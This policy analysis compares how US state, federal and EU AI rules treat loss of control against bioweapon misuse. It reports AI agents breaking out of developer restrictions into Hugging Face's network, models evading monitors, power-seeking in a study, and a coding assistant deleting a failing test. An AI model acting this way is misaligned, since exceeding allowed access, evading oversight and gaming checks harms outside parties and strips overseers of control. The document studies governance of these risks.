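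The Hugging Face break-in, ten months after Newsom signed SB-53, is the best-known example of AI agents escaping a developer's restrictions. Although SB-53 names loss of control, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the break-in and that Wiener calls this a mistake. The break-in apparently fell outside the law's definitions because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only other clause that might apply is the one on deception, but finding a gap in a company's network doesn't obviously deceive the company.

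Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports a possible fix. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB-1047, asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An investigator could establish both the bypass and the compromise from computer logs, without deciding whether the model was deceptive or how close the world had come to catastrophe. This trigger is much better, but it is narrow because it would miss a model that quietly sabotaged its own developer's research.

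### New York, Illinois and outside audits

The RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in 2025 went further than SB-53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed its requirements for reasonable safeguards and its ban on releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that largely replaced this approach with one modelled on California's. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

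Illinois's SB-315 would add outside audits. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB-813 and AB 1405, which set up a system for independent evaluation and audits of AI, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is ordinary audit work, and is no harder for misalignment than for bioweapons. But an auditor needs a standard to judge whether those tests were good enough, and none yet exists for tests of a model's disposition.

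### The European Code

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, but gives little detail on how. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. The Code is voluntary, but Georgetown University's CSET explains that regulators will presume that a developer following it complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign. A developer that refuses, as Meta did, must still satisfy the Act by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

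Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The other three definitions all describe something a model would enable, such as lowering the barriers for malicious actors. For loss of control, the Code instead lists possible sources, including misalignment, deception and power-seeking.

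Measure 4.1 requires developers to define measurable thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers", in terms of capabilities. The tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities", so including dispositions is optional. If tiers are unsuitable for an unusual risk, a developer may use another criterion, but this exception doesn't apply to the four compulsory risks. Loss of control is one of those four, so a signatory must write a measurable, capability-based tier for it, even if that is difficult.

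A tier for models that evade their monitors in more than 20% of trials when told to do so would satisfy this requirement, but a tier for models that seek power unprompted in more than 5% of ordinary tasks would not, at least by itself. Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level has the form that the Code requires. The Code also requires developers to describe a model's propensities in the report they send to the EU's AI Office, and an appendix lists ten kinds, including misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard to legal duties. But a developer can describe these candidly and still base its decision on capabilities alone.

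The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. GPT-6 Astra has reached the highest cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so if OpenAI used the same levels to comply with the Code, it would have to add a higher level.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must allow a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation, and give the AI Office a detailed justification that states the conditions under which it would fail. This is close to the safety case that the British regulator must approve before an oil platform can operate, except that the AI Office doesn't have to approve the justification before the model is released.

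European reporting rules are better suited to rogue agents than California's. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The Code expressly includes cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights out of secure storage, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits its wording. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a research model that its developer never put on the European market.

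| Measure | Main duty | Loss of control | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Covered through autonomous crimes and a shutdown requirement | A court, with the developer's peers as one guide |
| SB-53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Named, if it risks more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The developer |
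| RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to SB-53 | Similar to SB-53 | The developer |
| EU Code | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | One of four compulsory risks | The developer, in advance and with a justification to the AI Office |

### OpenAI's safety cases

Researchers had also proposed safety cases for AI by 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply the idea to training runs, though the company admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power there will be hard.

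*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, the team must argue that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are adequate. A colleague from outside the team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, to which the team must respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the argument, OpenAI must carry out a plan to pause every run that relied on it.

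None of this requires a number for misalignment, and several of the steps are easy to check. An inspector could ask for the dissent, the reply and the log of alerts. The procedure also produces specific claims that could be proved false. For example, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and tests this isolation by having its strongest models try to escape. A successful escape would disprove the claim that the isolation works, regardless of why the model escaped.

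In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for it less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The company had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The independent adviser responsible for checking the work did not do so properly. If experienced engineers could treat a safety case for a familiar aircraft as paperwork, AI developers could easily do the same under pressure to release a model.

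OpenAI's required dissent is a sensible defence against that, but everyone who can veto a run works for the company. The four outside evaluators it signed in November complement its safety cases but do not approve them. Zvi reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote in October that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. Zvi judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines might not be enough, but that fully implementing them would be a vast improvement.

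### Vague words and self-set standards

Critics of a duty of care can fairly object that engineers can't tell from the word "reasonable" what they have to do. American courts strike down laws that are too vague, though they tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law. Doctors, drivers and manufacturers all have a duty of reasonable care. But doctors can consult textbooks and the practices of thousands of colleagues, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their methods change every few months.

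Process rules reduce this uncertainty by letting each developer write its own standard, but that standard can be weak. ARI points out that SB-53 would let a company state in its published framework, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The evaluation group METR (2025) published a template framework based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB-53, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

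Developers have also separated what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB-53 that covers sabotage and loss of control, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company could then break a promise in the voluntary document without breaching the legal one. California's Attorney General could reply that SB-53 defines a framework broadly enough that the voluntary document might also qualify, and that the law's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

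There is also a reasonable case for letting developers set their own standards. Meat plants choose their own limits too, and a developer knows more about its models than any official does. CSET adds that under the EU Code a developer has to choose its limits in advance, so it can't adjust them just before a profitable release. This safeguard works only if the framework is hard to revise. The Code requires a record of every change, so the AI Office can at least see a convenient revision. The public may see much less, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

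### Verification and courts without a benchmark

ARI's other main objection is that SB-53 provides no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers, and the incidents of 2026 showed how much companies will disclose once a victim has gone public. But Anthropic found its own break-ins only by reviewing its records, and no whistleblower could have reported them without that review.

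California has partly accepted the criticism. On 18 November 2026 the state recommended safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). ARI lists all three as missing from SB-53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

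A court asked to enforce a duty of care, like the one in a draft before the US Senate, would lack a benchmark for misalignment. It could compare the developer with its peers, as SB-1047 proposed. The only developer that didn't monitor its training runs would have trouble defending itself. This comparison fails when the whole industry is careless. A court could then follow *The T.J. Hooper* and find that every developer fell short, but it would need expert witnesses, hired by both sides, to say what better practice looks like.

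Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. Its standards would give courts a minimum level of care to expect, and a developer that fell below it would be in legal trouble. The standards would be less useful for raising that minimum, because the companies that have to meet them would be writing them.

### Whether naming loss of control binds anyone

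SB-53 imposes duties on large developers that don't depend on a cut-off for how dangerous a model is. A developer covered by the law breaks it by ignoring loss of control altogether, because its framework has to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. It also breaks the law if it promises to test every model for attempts to evade monitoring and then skips the tests to meet a deadline, or if it tells the public that its tests found nothing when they found something. In either case, the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous.

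Suppose a developer writes that its safety team will judge loss-of-control risk case by case, and the team honestly judges that a worrying model is safe enough. The developer has probably complied with California's statute, which requires it to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards but sets no minimum for either. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover.

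In Europe, a signatory to the Code would also need a measurable tier for loss of control and a justification for treating the risk as acceptable before it could proceed. The AI Office could reject a tier that was obviously too lenient, and it could impose much larger fines than California can. Naming loss of control in the rules therefore does bind developers. California requires them to follow a procedure and be honest, while Europe holds them to a threshold they set themselves. If the AI Office and a developer disagreed about whether that threshold was strict enough, the office would have to make its case without an agreed measure of how likely the model was to escape control.

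## Why some safety advocates led with bioweapons in 2023

By the end of 2025, California and the European Union had both named loss of control in their rules. In 2023, when many legislators were first hearing about AI risks, some people who feared losing control of AI spoke to them mainly about bioweapons. This would count as deliberate framing if they did it because they expected legislators to take bioweapons more seriously. Several of them gave their reasons at the time or soon afterwards.

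### Amodei before the Senate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) groups the risks of AI by when he expected them. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as existing problems. In two to three years, he said, people might misuse AI for large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Later, developers might struggle to control autonomous systems, which at the extreme could threaten all of humanity.

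Amodei devoted one paragraph to the long-term risks and a whole section to biology. Search engines and textbooks don't explain some of the steps towards a biological weapon, and Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether its models could help with those steps. The models could fill in some of them, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from that, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in all of them within two to three years.

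Amodei also raised loss of control, telling the senators that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction but that he believed they were at least potentially real. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, and suggested that these could measure a model's capacity to escape control. But he said that tests for misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials should have top priority, because of "the mix of imminence and severity of threat".

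Accounts of the hearing differed in emphasis. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended the witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risks in its *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) emphasized biological attack. Reporters and editors therefore helped make biology the message of that day.

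### Two exercises with chatbots

The month before, researchers at MIT and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had published an account of a classroom exercise, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make such viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified one that could cause a pandemic. They also acknowledged that the chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that this was a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment.

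Two of the same researchers then joined a new team to study models with published weights. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to play openly malicious terrorists who wanted to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Participants could question both Meta's Llama 2 and a version whose safeguards other developers had removed. The original nearly always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained all the necessary information in one to three hours, though one person came close. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of removing the safeguards at about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the model.

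Neither exercise had a comparison group with only a search engine. Gopal and colleagues said their main concern was future models, and argued that publishing the weights of a capable enough model would defeat even perfect safeguards. They wanted developers who released weights, or failed to protect them, to be liable for damage above a set level and to carry insurance against it. This liability could cover a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model as well as one caused by a terrorist, but only after the weights had left the developer's control. It would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were running on OpenAI's own systems.

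### If-then commitments

Biology also became the standard example for a new kind of rule. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explains an idea he had helped to develop in 2023, while he worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI safety and biosecurity. The newsletter Transformer also credits METR, the researcher Paul Christiano and the British government. An if-then commitment has this form:

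*If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay deployment or development until they are.*

Karnofsky works through the case of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer would be allowed to deploy the model only where even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store it only where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the weights. A company could adopt this rule voluntarily, or a regulator could enforce it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks with similar commitments.

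Karnofsky considered the format an appealing compromise because people didn't have to agree on when the dangerous capability would arrive. Those who expected it soon would get safeguards soon, and those who thought it would never arrive could accept the rule because it would require little more than regular testing.

In a second essay, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), he proposed six capabilities that might trigger such commitments. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattacks, one persuasion, and one automating AI research or greatly speeding it up. He wanted each description to be specific enough to guide the design of a test, and looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

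In that essay, Karnofsky treats misalignment mainly as something to guard against once a model is capable enough. He lists "assurance against rogue AI" among the difficult safeguards that a commitment might require, and says the science of detecting and controlling such behaviour is young. He defined every trigger as a capability, so a model's disposition could not be one. But an if-then commitment doesn't have to be triggered by a capability. A developer could promise to stop work if its model deceived its overseers, and California's reporting rule for deceptive models has much the same kind of trigger.

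### The statements about extinction

The best-known public statements of 2023 did not lead with bioweapons. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories warned about propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Amodei, two months before his testimony. The statement mentions pandemics only for comparison and leaves out how AI might cause extinction, so people worried about terrorists and people worried about rogue AI could both sign.

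Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit in November. It covers both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns.

Some safety advocates led with bioweapons in 2023, but the movement as a whole did not. The emphasis on biology was strongest in technical papers and expert testimony to legislators, while the statements that collected famous signatures were mostly about extinction or control; Amodei used both messages within two months.

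### Three possible motives

The advocates may have believed that biological misuse would become dangerous before loss of control did. Amodei said so and described the study that had led him to that view. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reports that he told senators the medium-term risks posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Many of the others already worked on biology, so their interest in pandemics did not depend on AI. Kevin Esvelt, who helped write both MIT papers, had published on deliberate pandemics in 2022. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) records a grant, made ten months before ChatGPT came out, for fellowships in "AI or biosecurity policy".

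Amodei's forecast has held up only partly. His two to three years ended in July 2026. By then, companies had added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices, but the Boston laboratory trial had found no clear advantage for novices who used mid-2025 models. Also in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a mild case of the control problems that Amodei had placed in his last category. This happened about when he had expected the biological danger. His forecast may have been sincere but put the risks in the wrong order.

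A second possible motive is that biological misuse was easier to explain or to make policy about, and Amodei gave a version of this reason too. He wrote that the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them "hard to approach from a policy perspective", and that it might be best to begin with more imminent risks as practice. His statement is good evidence for this motive because he made it at the time, to legislators. But it is only one sentence, and it combines abstractness with distance, though a risk can be distant without being hard to measure.

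One of Gopal's co-authors later told critics online that policy audiences often found it less clear that models could help non-experts, and that the point would have been somewhat less clear without the exercise. That explains why the team ran the exercise, but not why it chose biology over misalignment. Karnofsky called his weapons case "a relatively clear example", meaning that it was free of the commercial and legal aims that shape corporate policies. He did not say he had chosen weapons because misalignment was harder to explain.

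The third possibility is that advocates used bioweapons as a tactic to win support for rules they wanted for other reasons. Amodei came closest to saying this when he proposed approaching long-term risks "indirectly". But he told the senators what he was doing, and he listed loss of control among the things to test for. Karnofsky's hope for a compromise was also tactical, though it concerned people who disagreed about timing. Neither of them, nor Gopal's co-author, described biology as a cover for worries about misalignment.

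Amodei's idea of practice is reasonable for some measures. An agency that learned to test models for biological misuse at checkpoints during training could use the same checkpoints to test whether the models evade oversight, and storing weights securely helps against both thieves and models that try to copy themselves out. But removing certain biology papers from training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Soice and colleagues recommended, would not have helped against the break-ins of 2026.

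### The funding network

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Fortune (2023) summarised as a report of covert influence. Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Earlier that year, it had also given RAND $5.5 million in April to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity. Three senators working with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a fellow who dealt with AI or biosecurity.

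Politico also described personal ties. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Amodei's sister. Critics feared that the licensing rules some people in the network favoured would protect the leading companies from competition. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said only a few companies could comply.

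The critics mainly charged that talk of extinction diverted Congress from present harms such as bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy. They did not claim that biology was crowding out misalignment, and the network promoted both subjects, sometimes in the same testimony. When Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, spoke to a Senate panel in September about existential risks from AI, he emphasised biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politico's reporting offers little support for the view that biology was a substitute for misalignment.

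The organisations rejected the accusations. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that it also funded people who didn't share its concerns, and that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller firms. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, though Politico found a 2022 document that invited candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said the programme valued ideological diversity.

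The network probably had some influence. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a major executive action expected the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which set a lower compute threshold for biological models, at the end of that month. Matheny was in a position to know, but he had a reason to credit his own organisation.

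### The quality of the evidence

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay published online that autumn, attacked the research itself. It traced every citation on biological risk in a policy paper about openly released models, and proposed two conditions for such evidence. The evidence should show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lack of information is a major obstacle to making a weapon. If other obstacles make up 99.9% of the difficulty, even a perfect chatbot can remove only the other 0.1%.

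By this standard the evidence was thin. Several policy papers, including one from the Center for AI Safety, cited the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group. The Center's paper also cited *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which leaves open whether chatbots teach such material better than search engines do. Anthropic had not published the data behind Amodei's claims. The essay's author added that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations involved, but did not decide between two explanations. The funder might have sincerely wanted to investigate the risk and paid for badly designed studies, or it might have wanted citations to support a ban on open-source AI that it already favoured.

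The criticism of the evidence was largely correct. Gopal's co-author agreed that a search-engine comparison would have made their study much more rigorous and that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) similarly criticized press headlines suggesting that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wanted them.

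Defenders had a better answer about future models. The policy paper that the essay examined recommended that developers assess each new model and withhold the weights if the risks outweighed the benefits. It did not claim that existing models were too dangerous to release. A model that could speed up cancer research could probably also help someone make a pathogen. This is a sensible argument for testing, but the classroom exercise adds almost nothing to it.

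A SecureBio employee also argued that biosecurity researchers have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. The essay's author replied that an organisation that wants laws based on secret information must be beyond reproach in its reasoning and funding. Controlled trials with harmless substitutes have since provided publishable evidence.

The suspicion about funding is weaker than the criticism of the methods. The essay accused Open Philanthropy of supporting research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were. But in 2024 RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy the year before, published the trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve teams' attack plans. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, and the essay cited work by a researcher there as evidence that knowledge is not the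 main obstacle to making a bioweapon. One researcher at another organisation that Open Philanthropy supported could recall only one project in 18 months that the funder had requested.

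## Whether legibility or framing explains the policy imbalance

The reasons advocates gave in 2023 can't show why AI rules focused on misuse, because Amodei gave both kinds of reason in the same testimony. Federal legislative proposals from 2026 are a better test. Drafters had three more years of evidence, and the July break-ins happened midway through drafting, so texts from before and after the break-ins can be compared.

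### Rival predictions

If legislators neglect misalignment because they can't measure it, the gap between coverage of misuse and misalignment should be small in lists of risks, since naming a risk requires no test. The gap should be widest in rules that need a threshold for what a model does, and it should shrink as incidents and better tests arrive. If advocates or companies instead deliberately emphasize bioweapons because audiences respond better to warnings about them, the gap should depend on who drafts the text, appear even in lists of risks, and persist after incidents occur.

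Other causes could produce an imbalance. Officials may think loss of control is unlikely. Companies may prefer rules about their customers to rules about their own laboratories. One political party may have taken up one danger and dismissed the other.

| Cause | Where misalignment should be most neglected | After the July break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Cut-offs on a model's abilities or conduct | The gap narrows |
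| Deliberate framing | Anything that advocates or companies write for politicians | The gap stays |
| Beliefs about probability | Anything by people who doubt the danger | The gap narrows if they change their minds |
| Industry interest | Duties that apply inside the laboratory | The gap stays or widens |
| Party politics | Texts from the party that dismisses the danger | Depends on its leaders |

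It is hard to tell whether beliefs or legibility explain the policy imbalance, because a break-in both persuades doubters and gives regulators something to count. One way to separate the two is to look at an author who already takes loss of control seriously. If that author still has less to propose about it than about misuse, doubt can't be the reason.

### The proposals and their status

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which makes recommendations to governments and lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in October the company was privately showing lawmakers a draft bill based on the framework. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or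 seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

Two bills reached the House of Representatives on 23 July. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. The largest developers would also need assessments by licensed outside evaluators. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, without going to a judge first. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill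 Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating their own bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would reportedly create a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block releases, though companies could challenge those blocks in court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. At the end of September, Everett and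 Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. The senators had not published any text by then.

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Lieu still hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the new Congress met in January, when he would join the House Democratic leadership, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

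| Proposal | Models or developers covered | Place of loss of control | Whether the Hugging Face break-in would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Above 10^25 operations, with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | One of four risks, and a reportable incident if it injures someone | Probably not, since nobody was injured |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for larger developers | One source of catastrophic risk, and a reportable incident even without injury | Probably, though the bill doesn't define loss of control |
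| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Over $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in revenue | The main subject | Apparently not, because it began in a test |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft (September) | The most advanced models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Very large developers, as in its framework | One of three grounds for blocking a model | Unlikely to justify blocking, since the damage was far smaller |

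### Lists and details

Every proposal whose contents are known lists loss of control as a danger. The FRONTIER Act, like California's SB-53, applies the same harm threshold to weapons assistance, to cyberattacks and other crimes that a model commits unsupervised, and to a model that evades control. The imbalance had therefore largely disappeared from the lists of dangers in these proposals.

This fits the legibility explanation but is hard to explain as deliberate framing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes two AI safety groups praising Lieu's bill on rogue AI, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the subject would put politicians off. One of the groups complained that no law guarantees a company can shut down a model that "slips out of human control", and Lieu himself warned that AI systems "can go rogue".

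The second half of Anthropic's framework, which recommends ways for society to withstand AI-related disasters, shows the same gap. It contains 13 recommendations on biology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling respirators, and 15 on cyberattacks. For loss of control and automated research together, it offers one paragraph with two "promising directions": detecting and responding to systems that act outside their developers' control, and building the means to contain them or shut them down. Anthropic explains that the agenda for these risks is "less mature", whereas work on biological and cyber resilience long predates frontier AI.

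Anthropic seems to have had less to recommend on loss of control than on the other risks. Doubt about the danger can't explain the imbalance, because the company considers all four risks severe and plausible in the near term. A wish to hide the subject can't explain it either, since the company lists loss of control beside the others and calls for much more work on it. Even *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the Anthropic web page that introduces the framework, is vague about the danger. It supports the cyber risk with a concrete finding, that models can now find critical software flaws at large scale. It predicts only that systems acting outside their developers' control could become much harder to control, which is nearly circular.

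The FRONTIER Act has a similar imbalance. It would require developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", but it wouldn't require thresholds for what a model tends to do. It also omits the requirement in California's SB-53 to plan for models that circumvent oversight inside the company. That omission is harder to attribute to the difficulty of measurement, because a company can write such a plan without measuring anything.

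Europe's Code of Practice, finished a year before the break-ins, follows the same pattern. It lists loss of control as one of four compulsory risks, but it requires thresholds based on capabilities and makes dispositions optional. American party politics can't have caused this reliance on capabilities. The drafters may have influenced the decision to list loss of control alongside the other three risks, though. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years about losing control of AI, chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code.

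Authorship probably mattered in the United States as well. Anthropic recommends California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act's definition follows it closely. Scott Wiener wrote the California law after the failure of SB-1047, which the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm had helped to sponsor. The gap therefore depends on who drafted the text, as the framing explanation predicts, but not in the direction it suggests. People worried about loss of control wrote it into the law openly, and later authors copied them, so the American texts are far from independent evidence.

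### Numbers that nobody wrote

If legibility explains the imbalance, the widest gap between misuse and misalignment rules should be in numerical thresholds. The federal proposals don't really test this, because the many numbers in them measure computing power, money and casualties. None of the public texts sets a cut-off for how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen, or for how often it may attack outsiders unprompted.

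No bill has included an uplift threshold, which counts somewhat against legibility as a cause. If measurability had drawn legislators to misuse, at least one of them might have used the available measure. Misuse is easier to measure than misalignment, but apparently not easy enough for legislators to set a number. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that agreed evaluation methods are missing for loss of control and "even" for cyber and CBRN capabilities. The framework would have left a government body to develop the methods later, together with the companies it was measuring.

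The FRONTIER Act would leave the problem to licensed evaluators. Applicants for a licence would have to propose benchmarks and metrics and show that they could keep risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator could at least start from an uplift trial for biological misuse, but the calculation for loss of control requires a probability on which experts differ widely.

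Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act sets a numerical threshold for misalignment. Conduct that neither the developer nor the operator intended becomes a "covered incident" if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. This threshold can be applied without testing the model's disposition, by establishing that the conduct was unintended and adding up the harm, but only after the harm has happened.

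The bill also lists three kinds of covered incident that have no cut-off. The broadest is a "loss-of-control scenario", defined as one in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that includes a coding assistant that deletes a failing test. If customers gave a model a million tasks a day, and it sought power in 1.4% of them, as the models in the *SysAdmin* study did, there would be 14,000 such scenarios daily. The company would have 15 days to report each one it knew about. Congress can evidently name misalignment in a bill, but an official would still have to decide which reports mattered.

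### Before and after the break-ins

The break-ins are not why these texts cover loss of control. Anthropic's framework came out a month earlier. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary that already includes models evading control, is dated the day of that admission. Republican Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill had also called for tests of loss-of-control scenarios, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

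The incidents changed the politics. Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced their bill. After Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins, Trahan called for hearings and wrote, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," according to CFO Dive.

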